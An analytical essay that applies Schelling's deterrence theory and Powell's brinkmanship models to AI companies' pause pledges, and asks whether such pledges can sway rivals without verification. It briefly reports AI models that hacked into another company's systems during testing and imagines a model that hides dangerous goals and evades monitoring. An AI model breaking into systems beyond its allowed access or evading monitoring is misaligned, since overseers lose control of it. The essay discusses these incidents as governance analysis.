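# AI developers' pause pledges and Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance: can they deter rivals without verification?

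## Threats, promises and pause pledges

A pause pledge is a public statement by an AI company that it will halt some of its training or deployment under stated conditions. The most important pledges come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 all three have published policies that name levels of AI capability at which they would add safeguards or stop, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic halted some training for a few weeks. These companies also compete, and their models are rarely more than a few months apart in capability, so a company that stops while the others continue can expect to fall behind.

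Does a company's pause pledge change what its rivals do, and can it do so if no outsider can check that the company keeps it? The best-known theory of how one party influences another without using force comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about nuclear deterrence in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). Part of his theory concerns the "threat that leaves something to chance" (here, a chance threat), which is a threat to create a shared risk of disaster that the threatener does not fully control. It is far from obvious that this idea applies to pause pledges. A race towards dangerous AI looks at first sight like a shared risk of disaster, but a chance threat raises the risk, whereas a pledge to stop offers to lower it.

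Anthropic's policy was a clear example of a pause pledge until February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described it as a binary trigger that required Anthropic to halt training once a model's capabilities crossed a set line, and to resume only if it was certain the model was safe. A rival reading this in 2024 might have doubted that Anthropic would stop with a model half finished and customers waiting. Even a rival that believed the pledge might have sped up to take those customers, rather than slowing down or carrying on as before.

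### Schelling's vocabulary

A commitment is a step that removes one's freedom to act otherwise later, or attaches a penalty to doing so. A smoker makes one by going on holiday deep in the wilds without cigarettes. Schelling (1980), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, a chapter of the earlier book, gives the example of a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him, as the seller knows. Announcing that $16,000 is his limit would not persuade the seller, since both know he would go higher. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling points out that the seller can offer the third person a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, so a commitment holds only if whoever has the power to cancel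 it refuses to do so.

A threat is a commitment to harm the other side if it does not comply, as when a driver threatens to ram any car that will not give way. The person making the threat would rather not carry it out, since ramming wrecks both cars. A warning only states what the speaker would do anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser he will call the police is giving a warning, but one who says he will shoot is usually making a threat, because most householders would rather not shoot.

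A small game shows why the threat needs a commitment. The first player can share, which gives him 1, or grab. If he grabs, the second player can accept this, which gives him 2 and her 1, or wreck everything, which leaves both with 0. She would like to threaten to wreck everything, but once he has grabbed, she does better by accepting. He knows this, so he grabs. If she has bound herself to wreck everything when he grabs, grabbing gets him 0, so he shares. A penalty for backing down could bind her, but it has to be larger than the 1 she would gain by backing down, and he has to know about it.

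Credibility is the degree to which the other side believes a threat or promise would be carried out. Schelling remarks that a man at the door who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Visible loopholes lower credibility because the other side expects the threatener to use them. Relying on cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice and bind nobody, also lowers it. A move that requires a sacrifice or closes off a choice provides evidence of intent that cheap talk does not.

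A promise is a commitment to do something the other side wants, often against one's own later interest, such as repaying a loan. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations because few people would lend money to a company they could not take to court. Without some means of enforcement, promises can be hard to make. A kidnapper who has lost his nerve would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly swear to keep quiet, but neither can find a way to make the oath binding once the prisoner is free. Often nobody can observe whether the other party has kept a promise. An employer cannot watch every employee who has agreed not to steal, and may have to settle for a rule that counts a certain loss of stock as theft.

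Schelling admits that the line between promises and threats is hard to draw exactly. He suggests defining a promise as a commitment that the other party can enforce or release as it chooses. By that test, a voluntary pause pledge is a rather weak promise, because rivals can neither enforce it nor release the developer from it.

The last two terms, deterrence and compellence, differ in what one wants the other side to do. Deterrence means stopping an act before it starts. Compellence, a term Schelling introduced in *The Art of Commitment*, means causing an act. If I park my car across your path, I deter you from driving through, and I can sit there as long as I like. To compel me to move, you have to drive at me so fast that only I can prevent the crash. Compellence therefore requires the side making the threat to move first and set a deadline, while deterrence mostly requires it to wait.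 Both need an assurance as well as a threat. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes he won't be shot if he stands still.

Schelling notes that getting someone to stop what he is already doing is closer to compellence than to deterrence, even though "stop" sounds like deterrence. Frontier developers are already training their models, so anyone who hopes that one company's pledge will halt the others is hoping for compellence, the harder of the two. Keeping a rival from starting a particular training run would be ordinary deterrence.

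### What a developer can pause

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. A capability tripwire is the level of capability at which the developer says it will add safeguards or stop. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and set out its general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if it needs time to add them.

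Karnofsky's example is a model that could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of building and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer may offer such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that coaching. It must also keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to reach them. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy nor store the model. Karnofsky thinks that in practice this probably means pausing further development once the warning signs appear, before the model has clearly reached the tripwire.

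"Pause" can mean several things. In November 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the first large stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the main purpose was better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning a model that more reliably does what its makers intend (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

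In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model tries things out and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. The pauses of summer 2026 concerned this stage. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Both companies identified their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem.

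A developer can also restrict its internal use of a finished model. Anthropic is trying out a rule under which it waits 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Staff can study the new model in the meantime. A developer can also hold back release, which customers notice. In 2024, OpenAI's framework ruled out releasing a model whose risk score was still "high" after safeguards, but ruled out further development only if the score was still "critical".

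A rival will want to know which stages of development a pledge covers. A company that delays a release can keep improving the model in private, while delaying pretraining also delays every stage that depends on it.

Pacing, a term that came into use in 2026, means deliberately slowing capability gains without stopping all development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for it to give work on preventing the risks time to keep up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him as calling a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", while adding that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. This is also a pause pledge, though Anthropic alone judges whether its condition has been met.

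### Four kinds of pledge

Pledges also differ in what the stopping depends on.

- Under an unconditional pledge, the developer stops at its tripwire whatever its rivals do.
- Under a pledge conditional on its own lead, the developer stops only if it is far enough ahead to afford the delay.
- A reciprocal pledge binds the developer only while named rivals also pause.
- Where the law requires a pause, the state sets the condition for every developer in its reach and can punish a breach.

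Anthropic's policies have come close to the first three in turn. According to the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its earlier policy set safeguards "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy covered both development and deployment. The February 2026 version is looser. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* reports that the company would now consider a delay if it had a "significant lead", or if there were strong evidence that everyone developing highly capable models was applying robust safety measures. The second condition resembles the reciprocal pledge, but it requires safeguards from rivals, which may or may not involve a pause.

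The legal kind was still a proposal at the end of 2026. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) describes Amodei's version, which would initially bar a developer for 60 to 90 days from using a markedly stronger model to improve later ones. A regulator could extend the wait. The companies tend to ask for the reciprocal and legal kinds together. Huamani and Chan (2026) observe in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but that their proposals depend on one another's cooperation and partly on government.

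The categories in the list can overlap. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) concedes that the old policy gave the impression that the company had irrevocably bound itself. Yet Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had stated in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The pledge that looked unconditional therefore had a reciprocal clause. In the house sale example, Anthropic was both the buyer who made the bet and the third person who could call it off. A developer can also pause without having pledged anything, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to do so whenever it thinks fit.

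Schelling distinguishes a plain commitment, which fixes what one will do, from a threat, which fixes how one will respond. An unconditional pledge is a plain commitment, since the developer will stop at its tripwire however the rival behaves. A pledge that depends on the developer's lead takes account of the rival's position in the race but does not require the rival to do anything. A reciprocal pledge does include a response to the rival's behavior. It resembles a game in which Schelling has one player make a promise and a threat at once: if you hold back, I will not take advantage of it, and if you do not, I will bring about the outcome that is worse for us both. That player needs both, because without the promise the other player gains nothing by holding back, and without the threat he does better by going ahead.

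### Two meanings of "tripwire"

The word "tripwire" makes AI policy sound more like Cold War strategy than it is. A military tripwire force is a small force that a country stations where its loss would draw the country into a war. The standard example is the garrison in West Berlin, a city surrounded by Soviet-controlled territory. The garrison had about 7,000 American soldiers, or 12,000 counting the allies, and could not have held off the Soviet army. Schelling wrote of what these soldiers could do, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would have left the United States no graceful way to stay out of a war.

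A capability tripwire has the opposite effect on its owner. When a model crosses it, the developer adds safeguards or stops, and a developer that stops drops out of the race, at least for a time. The trigger also differs. In Berlin, a Soviet attack would have set off the tripwire, so the Soviet Union could avoid the consequences by not attacking. A developer's own model sets off a capability tripwire, so a rival has no forbidden act to refrain from. The rival suffers no harm when this happens and may gain some customers.

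The Berlin garrison also stood on a boundary that both armies could see. A developer learns whether it has reached the tripwire by testing its own model, and Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that it could not yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations would decide this. The developer therefore has room for judgement, which the garrison was supposed to eliminate. If any of the voluntary pledges resembles the garrison, it is the reciprocal one, and only in its second half, under which the developer will resume training if a rival does.

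## How a threat that leaves something to chance works

If a developer resumes training because a rival did, both are back in a race that might end badly for both. The rival might doubt a threat to resume, since the developer would suffer too. Schelling worked on the same problem in a 1959 paper for the RAND Corporation, an American defense think tank, and the paper later became chapter 8 of *The Strategy of Conflict*.

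To deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe in the 1950s, the United States could threaten an all-out nuclear attack. The Soviet Union would have responded to such an attack by striking American cities. A president who carried out the threat once Soviet troops were in Hamburg would have lost far more than Hamburg, and Soviet leaders could work that out in advance.

Vaguer wording does not make a threat more credible. Schelling points out that anyone who says he *may* retaliate admits that he may not, and so keeps the choice for himself. His opponent will guess that he would rather avoid the harm he would suffer by retaliating. If the opponent goes ahead and nothing happens, the guess was right, and the next threat will be less credible.

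The solution is to leave the final decision partly to chance. The threatener starts something that could end in disaster whether or not he wants it to, rather than saying that he will, or even might, choose to cause it.

### Rocking the boat

Two people are in a rowing boat, and the first refuses to row. If the other says "Row, or I'll drown us both", the first won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, the first has a reason to row, because the boat may tip over even though neither wants it to.

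The threat requires both people to be in the boat. The man rocking it takes the same risk as his companion, which is why he rocks it instead of tipping it over. In Schelling's main case, the shared danger was that a crisis or a small war would grow into a general nuclear war.

He must also be unable to fully control the rocking. In a nuclear crisis, the uncertainty might come from a false alarm, a mechanical failure, a panicking officer or a misreading of what the other side is about to do. Schelling adds that even a sober government does not know exactly what it will do in a crisis, because the decision may depend on who is in the room or whether someone has finished a study. He therefore compares the brink of war to a slope that gets steeper on the way down, where either of two climbers roped together may slip and take the other with him. He rejects the usual picture of the brink as the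 edge of a cliff, because a person standing there falls only if he jumps.

The other side has to notice the danger. A government has to do things that leave everyone a little less sure that events will stay under control, such as sending more troops or introducing a new kind of weapon. Announcing that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today would do no good.

Finally, the companion needs a way to end the risk. Schelling's ideal device is a black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, and on one unlucky number the box sets off a total war. The owner shows the Russians how it works and that he can't turn it off. It stops only when they have met his demands. If it kept spinning after that, they would have no reason to meet them.

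He also gives a rougher example. A European country with a few nuclear weapons wants the Soviet army out of Hungary. Nobody would believe a threat of suicidal attack, so the country sends one missile a day over the Soviet Union, each carrying a warhead and a random device that may detonate it. Even if the Soviet leaders assume that the country will do everything it can to avoid total war, they have to wonder how long anyone can avoid it with missiles occasionally exploding overhead.

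A chance threat keeps its force even when the disaster doesn't happen, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe. The threat also doesn't have to be intentional. Schelling suggests that the Soviet Union may have held back from minor aggression in the 1950s partly because each crisis put American forces on alert, which made accidents more likely. That risk could deter the Soviets even if American leaders would have preferred not to run it.

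### The arithmetic

Suppose a rival would gain 10 by crossing some line. If it crosses and the threatener gives way, the threatener loses 20. In a disaster, each would lose 200. These numbers are illustrative, and in a real case nobody could measure them with confidence.

With these numbers, a deliberate threat of disaster fails to deter the rival. Once the rival has crossed the line, the threatener would have to lose 200 to save 20, so the rival crosses because it knows the threatener has no reason to carry out the threat.

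Now suppose the threatener starts a process that has a probability *r* of ending in disaster if the rival persists. The rival would lose 200*r* on average to gain 10. If it would keep the gain even in the disaster, it does better to hold back when *r* is above 10/200, or 5%. If the disaster destroys the gain too, the rival compares 10(1 − *r*) with 200*r*, and the threshold falls to 10/210, or about 4.8%. Schelling's formula for the smallest risk that will work, 1/(1 + *X*), also gives 4.8%. Here *X*, the rival's loss in the disaster divided by its gain from crossing the line, is 20.

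The threatener has to be willing to run the risk too. If it gives way, it loses 20 for certain. If it runs the risk, it loses 200*r* on average, provided that the rival withdraws if disaster does not come first. It will therefore run the risk only if *r* is below 20/200, or 10%. Any risk between about 5% and 10% is high enough to deter the rival and low enough for the threatener to accept. At 7%, each side's average loss from disaster is 14, which is less than the 20 the threatener would lose by giving way but more than the 10 the rival would gain.

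There may be no risk high enough to make the rival give way that the threatener would also accept. A rival that expects to lose only 50 in the disaster will persist until the risk reaches about 17%, which is more than the threatener will accept. The threat also fails if the threatener would lose only 8 by giving way, because it then won't run a risk above 4%. Chance threats therefore suit a party that has more at stake than its rival, when both dread the disaster.

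The 10% limit assumes that the threatener bears the whole risk before the rival has had time to withdraw, but sometimes it bears only part of it. A watchdog fierce enough to bite burglars will probably also bite some innocent visitors, but less often. If the risk falls by half when the rival complies, the threatener can set a 20% risk for a rival that does not comply.

A small risk also does the threatener less harm when the threat fails. Some rivals will cross the line regardless, perhaps because they misunderstood the threat or can no longer stop their own people. A threatener that had somehow bound itself to certain disaster would lose 200 each time it faced such a rival, so its threat would be worth making only if the chance of facing one were below 10%. With a 5% risk of disaster, the threatener loses 29 on average when a rival defies it (5% of 200, plus 95% of 20), and the threat is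 worth making even if the chance of defiance is 68%.

The risk often builds up over time. Schelling imagines a 1% risk of disaster for each week that the other side refuses to comply. Over ten weeks, the total risk is 9.6% rather than 10%, since the disaster can happen only once. Judged from the start, the threatener in the example would be willing to continue for about ten weeks, while the rival would reach its limit in the fifth.

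This kind of threat depends on the risk coming in degrees. Schelling describes a driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun. The driver accelerates and says he will kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. This may work, because driving faster is more dangerous. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would never go that fast, and the hitchhiker would know it.

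### The contest of resolve

The political scientist Robert Powell turned these ideas into formal models. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of disaster that it would run in order to prevail. The formula is

*R* = (*w* + *s*) / (*w* + *d*),

where *w* is what the state gains by prevailing, *s* is what it loses by submitting and *d* is what it loses in the disaster. The threatener in the example only wants to keep what it has, so its *w* is 0, its *s* is 20 and its resolve is 20/200, or 10%. The rival gains 10 by prevailing and loses nothing by staying where it is. Its resolve is 10/210, or 4.8%.

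Powell compares a crisis to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. Each state decides how much risk it will accept before it quits, and the state willing to accept more wins. The crisis ends when the other state quits, so both states will have run the amount of risk that the loser was willing to accept.

If both sides know which has more resolve, neither takes any risk. The rival in the example knows that the threatener would accept a risk of up to 10%, which is more than the rival would accept. If it crossed the line, it would run a risk and then back down with nothing gained, so it does better not to cross. On this account, a chance threat that works perfectly produces no visible confrontation, and the two sides run risks only when they disagree about who will give way.

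Crises arise from incomplete information. Neither side knows the other's resolve, so each may hold on because it thinks the other will soon give up. A state's resolve is the greatest risk it would accept if victory were certain. In one of Powell's calculations, each state believes there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A state whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%, because in a crisis running more risk only somewhat improves its chance of victory.

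Suppose the two sides in the example have already survived several weeks of a 1% weekly risk. They can't undo the risk they have already taken, so each has only the next week to consider. If the threatener will give up at the end of that week unless the rival does so first, holding on until then is worthwhile only if the rival has at least a one in eleven chance of giving up first. The rival has less at stake, so for it to hold on, the threatener's chance of giving up first must be at least about one in five.

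The danger is low when either side is plainly tougher than the other, and greatest somewhere between those two extremes. In Powell's auction, a state can also push harder if it has a reputation for toughness, deserved or not, so a state with modest resolve can outlast a more determined one.

An earlier paper, Powell's (1988) *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, went further and called it "misleading" to describe brinkmanship as a contest of resolve. In its model, the more resolute state does not always prevail, and more resolve can make a state less likely to prevail. According to the paper, clearing up misperceptions may also make a crisis less stable. Rivals who understand each other better are therefore not necessarily safer.

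None of these models requires anyone to be reckless. Powell complains that critics often treat real governments' reluctance to take risks as evidence against brinkmanship. In his model, too, states are reluctant to raise the risk, and do so only because they are even more reluctant to back down. He cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who concluded that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 leading officials thought nuclear war could come without either side deliberately choosing it, accepted some risk of it, and consciously used this risk to influence the Soviet Union. This is decent evidence that governments sometimes think the way Schelling described, though it does not show how large the risk was.

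A shared risk can also weaken the side that relies on it. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models a defender that chooses how strong an army to build before a challenger decides whether to attack. Any war between them carries a constant risk of accidental nuclear escalation while it lasts. To deter an attack, the defender must make war unattractive to the challenger and be willing to fight. A higher nuclear risk makes war less attractive to the challenger, but it also makes the defender less willing to fight.

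In a made-up example using Schram's equations, each side values the disputed territory at 6, loses 8 per unit of time while fighting, and would lose 100 in a nuclear exchange. The constant for how quickly conventional wars end is set at 1. With no nuclear risk, the defender needs an army with a 75% chance of winning the conventional war. With a nuclear risk of 0.04 per unit of time, 50% is enough. At 0.08, the defender needs 62.5%, because with a weaker army it would rather give up the territory than fight, and the challenger would know it.

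Schram also argues that a state that fears escalation may strike harder to finish sooner, because a short war offers fewer chances for an accident. He thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so decisively. A chance threat could therefore backfire, since the rival may respond by crossing the line as fast as it can.

### Burned bridges

A more familiar way to make a terrible threat believable is to remove the option of not carrying it out. An army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy knows the army will have to fight. A government might build a machine that responds automatically, or hand the decision to someone who would want to retaliate. In the late 1950s, some people proposed sharing nuclear weapons with allies for this second reason. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) lists binding oneself irrevocably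 as one of four ways to make a threat plausible. The others are putting up a forfeit, as the house buyer did with his bet; leaving the victim unsure what would be rational; and appearing, or being, irrational.

A chance threat is easy to confuse with an irrevocable commitment because the threatener gives up some control in both. An irrevocable commitment removes the choice about whether to respond, while a chance threat leaves the outcome uncertain and the threatener may still be able to call it off. The man in the boat can stop rocking it whenever he likes, so his companion may wait to see whether he gets scared and stops. Schelling's black box is both an irrevocable commitment and a chance threat, since its owner can't stop it but it probably won't go off today.

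A threat of risk also does the threatener less harm when it fails than a threat of certain disaster. In the example, the threatener loses 200 if the rival defies an irrevocable commitment to disaster, but only 32.6 on average if the rival defies a 7% risk to the end. The difference is greater still for compellence, because the punishment has to begin before the other side has complied. Starting a certain disaster would be pointless, whereas a small risk leaves the other side time to give way.

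Neither method works if the other side can't see it. An army that burns its bridges in thick fog has given up its retreat, but the enemy will attack as though the army could still retreat. Schelling warns that a party may commit itself, fail to communicate this, and condemn both sides to the outcome neither wanted. A hidden chance threat has the same defect, because the rival behaves as if the risk were zero while both sides still face it.

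Showing the evidence can help the enemy. A country may have to demonstrate a weapon to prove that it can get through an enemy's defenses, and the demonstration helps the enemy improve those defenses. Stationing troops in a place in advance proves that a country means to fight for it, but Schelling notes that this also lets the enemy know exactly where the troops are.

### Do small garrisons deter?

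The tripwire force is the best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice. Schelling described the Western forces in Europe as a series of tripwires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the daily probability of general war rose as an invader moved from one to the next. He thought it was too simple to see a garrison like the one in Berlin as an irrevocable commitment.

Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, doubt that small forces deter anyone. They argue that a small garrison probably can't stop an attacker from seizing what it wants and digging in, which would leave the defender having to drive the attacker out instead of deterring the attack. They add that the deaths of the garrison might not be enough to bring the defender's country into the war. They conclude that a force deters only if it is large enough to change the local balance of power. War on the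 Rocks summarizes this as an argument that Schelling was wrong.

They test the claim on three twentieth-century attempts at deterrence, including the successful American effort to deter North Korea in 1949. The United States withdrew its last combat troops from the South that summer, leaving about 500 advisers, and the North invaded in June 1950. That fits their argument, but by then the Soviet Union had also tested an atomic bomb and the communists had won in China. The United States went to war for South Korea anyway, which suggests that deterrence failed as much because of what North Korea expected as because of what America was prepared to do. Three cases can't separate these explanations.

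*Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, defends the tripwire, arguing that a small force does tie the defender's hands because of nationalism at home. It appeared three years before Reiter and Poast's article, so it is not a response to them, but their conclusions differ on whether a country will go to war over a small number of dead soldiers.

Broader data show that the soldiers' location matters. Gartzke and Kagotani (2017), in *Being There*, studied American alliances since the Second World War. Deterrence failed less often for allies with a larger share of American forces on their own territory, and more often for those with a larger share nearby but outside their borders. Nearby forces can either come to help or stay away, so an opponent is less certain of what they will do. The result supports the idea that visible presence makes a commitment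 more credible. It doesn't show whether a few hundred soldiers would have deterred as well as fifty thousand, so it can't settle the argument about tripwires.

By this arithmetic, whether a small garrison deters an attack seems to depend on how much the attacker would lose in a wider war. An attacker that would gain 10 from the attack but lose 200 in a wider war should hold back even if it sees only a one in twenty chance that killing the garrison would lead to that war. Reiter and Poast's doubts about public anger would not rule out deterrence in that case. If the attacker would lose only 20, the chance of a wider war has to exceed one in three, so a garrison whose death might not provoke a response is much less likely to deter. Berlin was a better place for a small garrison than most because the wider war there would have been nuclear.

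### What an application has to show

Powell gives two conditions for applying his model to a conflict. There has to be an outcome that both sides consider worse than giving in, and their efforts to get their way have to raise the risk of it. Schelling's account of control, timing and evidence adds several more. Anyone who claims to have found a chance threat in a new setting should be able to show that:

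1. Both sides would rather give way than suffer the disaster, and the rival believes that the disaster would hurt it too.
2. The threatener's action makes the disaster more likely than it would otherwise be.
3. While the danger lasts, neither side can be sure of preventing the disaster. If the threatener can always step in at the last moment, the rival has little to fear.
4. The risk comes in degrees, and some degree of it is too much for the rival but still bearable for the threatener.
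5. The rival can reduce the risk by complying, has time to do so, and can't escape it just as well by crossing the line faster.
6. The rival can see where the line is, that the risk is real, and that its own behavior makes the risk rise or fall.

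## The view that a pledge can move rivals even if nobody can check it

Stopping a training run does not make a disaster more likely, so a plain pause pledge cannot be a threat that leaves something to chance. It might still change what rivals do. People who think so believe one company's example would move enough rivals, officials and voters to justify stopping before anyone has worked out how to inspect. They do not expect every competitor to stop, and most of them would welcome inspections.

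People who hold this view have five effects in mind. A real pause costs money, which suggests the company means what it says. It may also convince rivals and governments that the danger is real, and it gives other companies something definite to copy. Staff, customers and journalists may come to favor the cautious company, which puts pressure on the others. Finally, a company that has publicly promised to stop will damage its reputation if it carries on. The first four effects could follow from a pause that nobody had promised, so only the last needs a pledge.

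### The case for stopping alone

The most detailed account of how a unilateral pause might work comes from Ruby (2026), in *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History [Fiction]*, an imaginary news report written for the forum LessWrong on April 1. In the story, Anthropic stops training new models, gives no date for resuming and continues to sell the old ones. The decision wipes out $150–250 billion of the company's value, so onlookers find it hard to dismiss as publicity. Within two days, a bill to halt the building of data centers gains eight cosponsors in Congress, five governments call for emergency negotiations, and China's foreign ministry asks for more international cooperation.

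Ruby invented this scenario to answer the claim that a unilateral pause would be foolish because worse companies would move ahead. Yet none of the rivals in the story pauses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praises Anthropic and offers its staff jobs, Google DeepMind asks about the evidence, and Elon Musk makes a joke. Nearly all of the pause's imagined effect comes through governments. When readers objected, Ruby conceded that the reactions come too fast and are unlikely to all happen.

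Anthropic's decision not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally, because the model was so good at hacking, gives the argument some support. The company published a report on the model in April 2026 and, according to CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, gave selected technology firms access so that defenders could get ahead of attackers. Supporters of a pause point out that governments took notice, and that the head of Germany's information security agency called for a German AI safety institute. But officials were reacting to the model's abilities as well as to Anthropic's restraint, and they might have been more alarmed if the company had put the model on sale.

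That summer, some forum writers proposed that Anthropic stop improving its models for three months, put everything into safety research, offer outsiders some way to check, and ask other developers to join. They expected this to put great pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose chief executives have both said something like "if the others stop, we would stop too". They doubted that the less willing companies could catch up much in three months.

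They also answered the claim that a careful company must stay in front. If making advanced AI safe is easy, they argued, whoever leads will manage it, since no company wants to lose control of its own models. If it is extremely hard, the careful company will fail too. Staying in front therefore helps only if Anthropic would solve the problem and its rivals would not. This is a good argument against complacency, but that middle case isn't far-fetched, since a rival able to make its model safe might still skip the work because it is slow and expensive. Other forum users replied that a company can use this tactic only once, and that it is very unlikely to start a worldwide pause.

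### Paying now and paying later

A costly signal is an act that a party without the claimed intention would lose too much by imitating. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two types that state leaders use. A leader ties his hands by arranging to suffer later if he does not follow through, usually by promising in front of people who can punish him. He sinks costs by spending money up front, whatever happens later, as when he mobilizes troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either type.

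A company that pledges to pause is trying to tie its own hands. It gives up nothing when it makes the pledge, but it expects to suffer if it breaks its word. An actual pause is a sunk cost, because the company can't get the lost weeks back even if it later returns to full speed. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in 2023 and counted public commitments to test models as a way of tying hands. It also treated Anthropic's early decision to hold back its Claude model until another company had released something similar as a costly signal, though a rush still followed the release of ChatGPT.

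An invented example shows why lost revenue might make a pause persuasive. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth 5 to a company, through easier hiring and friendlier regulators, and a pause costs 8. A company that only wants the reputation would lose 3 by pausing, so it carries on. A company that believes further training is dangerous also values avoiding the danger at 6, so it gains 3 by pausing. Anyone who sees a pause can then conclude that the company is worried. If the pause costs only 4, perhaps because the company had to make security repairs anyway, both companies would pause, and observers couldn't tell which one was worried.

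This reasoning can fail if the pause succeeds. Suppose rivals respond by slowing down, and this is worth another 6 to a company that plans to race ahead later. The insincere company now gains 11 and loses 8 by pausing, so it pauses too. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, find the same problem when a state on its way to a decisive lead in AI tries to reassure its enemies. An aggressive state gains more from reassuring them than a restrained one does, so it will accept any sunk cost that the restrained state would accept. The problem is less serious for a pause than for most signals, because a company that really pauses to make others stop has still halted its own development.

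The greater worry is that a company might only appear to stop. A neighboring country can see troops mobilizing, but a rival cannot see whether a training run has ended. It might notice months later that an expected model has not appeared. Withholding a finished model is a better signal than pausing training, because customers know at once that they can't buy it. The company's accounts may not help much either, because a company that stops training but keeps selling its existing models, as in Ruby's story, could have good revenue for some time.

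Time also works against a pause. Slantchev points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) that mobilization both sinks costs and ties hands, because the extra troops improve a country's chance of winning and so make it readier to fight. A developer that pauses, by contrast, gets weaker relative to its rivals each week. The longer it waits, the more reason it has to resume, and its rivals know this.

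### What rivals can infer from a pause

How much a pause should change a rival's estimate of the danger depends heavily on how often the rival thinks the developer would pause for other reasons. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the next generation of models is seriously dangerous, and that the developer would pause 60% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. A pause should then raise the rival's estimate from 30% to 72%. If the rival instead thinks the developer would pause 40% of the time without any real danger, for publicity or to save money, its estimate should rise only to 39%.

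Critics saw another reason in June 2026, when two senior Anthropic staff, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, published a call for a coordinated slowdown. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported their warning that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human oversight. The blog Live in the Future noted that Anthropic was filing that week for a share sale at a valuation of $965 billion, and that it had dropped its own pause mechanism 101 days earlier. Some critics called the proposal cover for the share sale, according to The Executive Brief. A warning that a product might escape human control also implies that the product is very powerful, and Altman has reportedly described such talk as "clearly incredible marketing".

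This is a strong objection to the June call, which required Anthropic to give up little. It doesn't prove bad faith, as Live in the Future admits, and a winning company has less reason than a struggling one to ask everyone to slow down. The objection is much weaker against a company that gives up sales.

A rival might also believe the warning and speed up. If a developer stops because its model has crossed a capability tripwire, competitors learn that the capability is within reach. A company that thought the capability was two years away may decide to spend more on it. Details make the warning more convincing, but they may also help others build the same capability.

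One reader of Ruby's story raised this difficulty but insisted that Anthropic would have to publish specific evidence, because moral seriousness would not convince other companies that they had something to fear. In 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman with a vague statement that he had not been consistently candid, and he was back within days. An unexplained pause might be no more effective, because people would spend their time wondering about the motive.

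Another reader, Thomas Kwa, sketched a pause that deals with this objection. In his scenario, Anthropic finds that its best model is nearly capable of catastrophic harm, has dangerous goals, and evades monitoring. The company spends weeks trying to fix the model and learns through back channels that its rivals have seen similar problems. Outside assessors, including the UK's AI Security Institute, review the evidence before Anthropic presents it to the other developers and to Congress.

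Kwa's story is more believable than Ruby's, but it requires somebody trustworthy to confirm that the danger exists, even though nobody has to confirm that Anthropic has stopped. Confirming the danger is easier, because an assessor can examine one model without searching every data center for a secret training run. Kwa's story also suggests that the evidence would persuade rivals more than the pledge would. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman began talking about pacing after OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face, not because a competitor had made a pledge.

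### An example to copy

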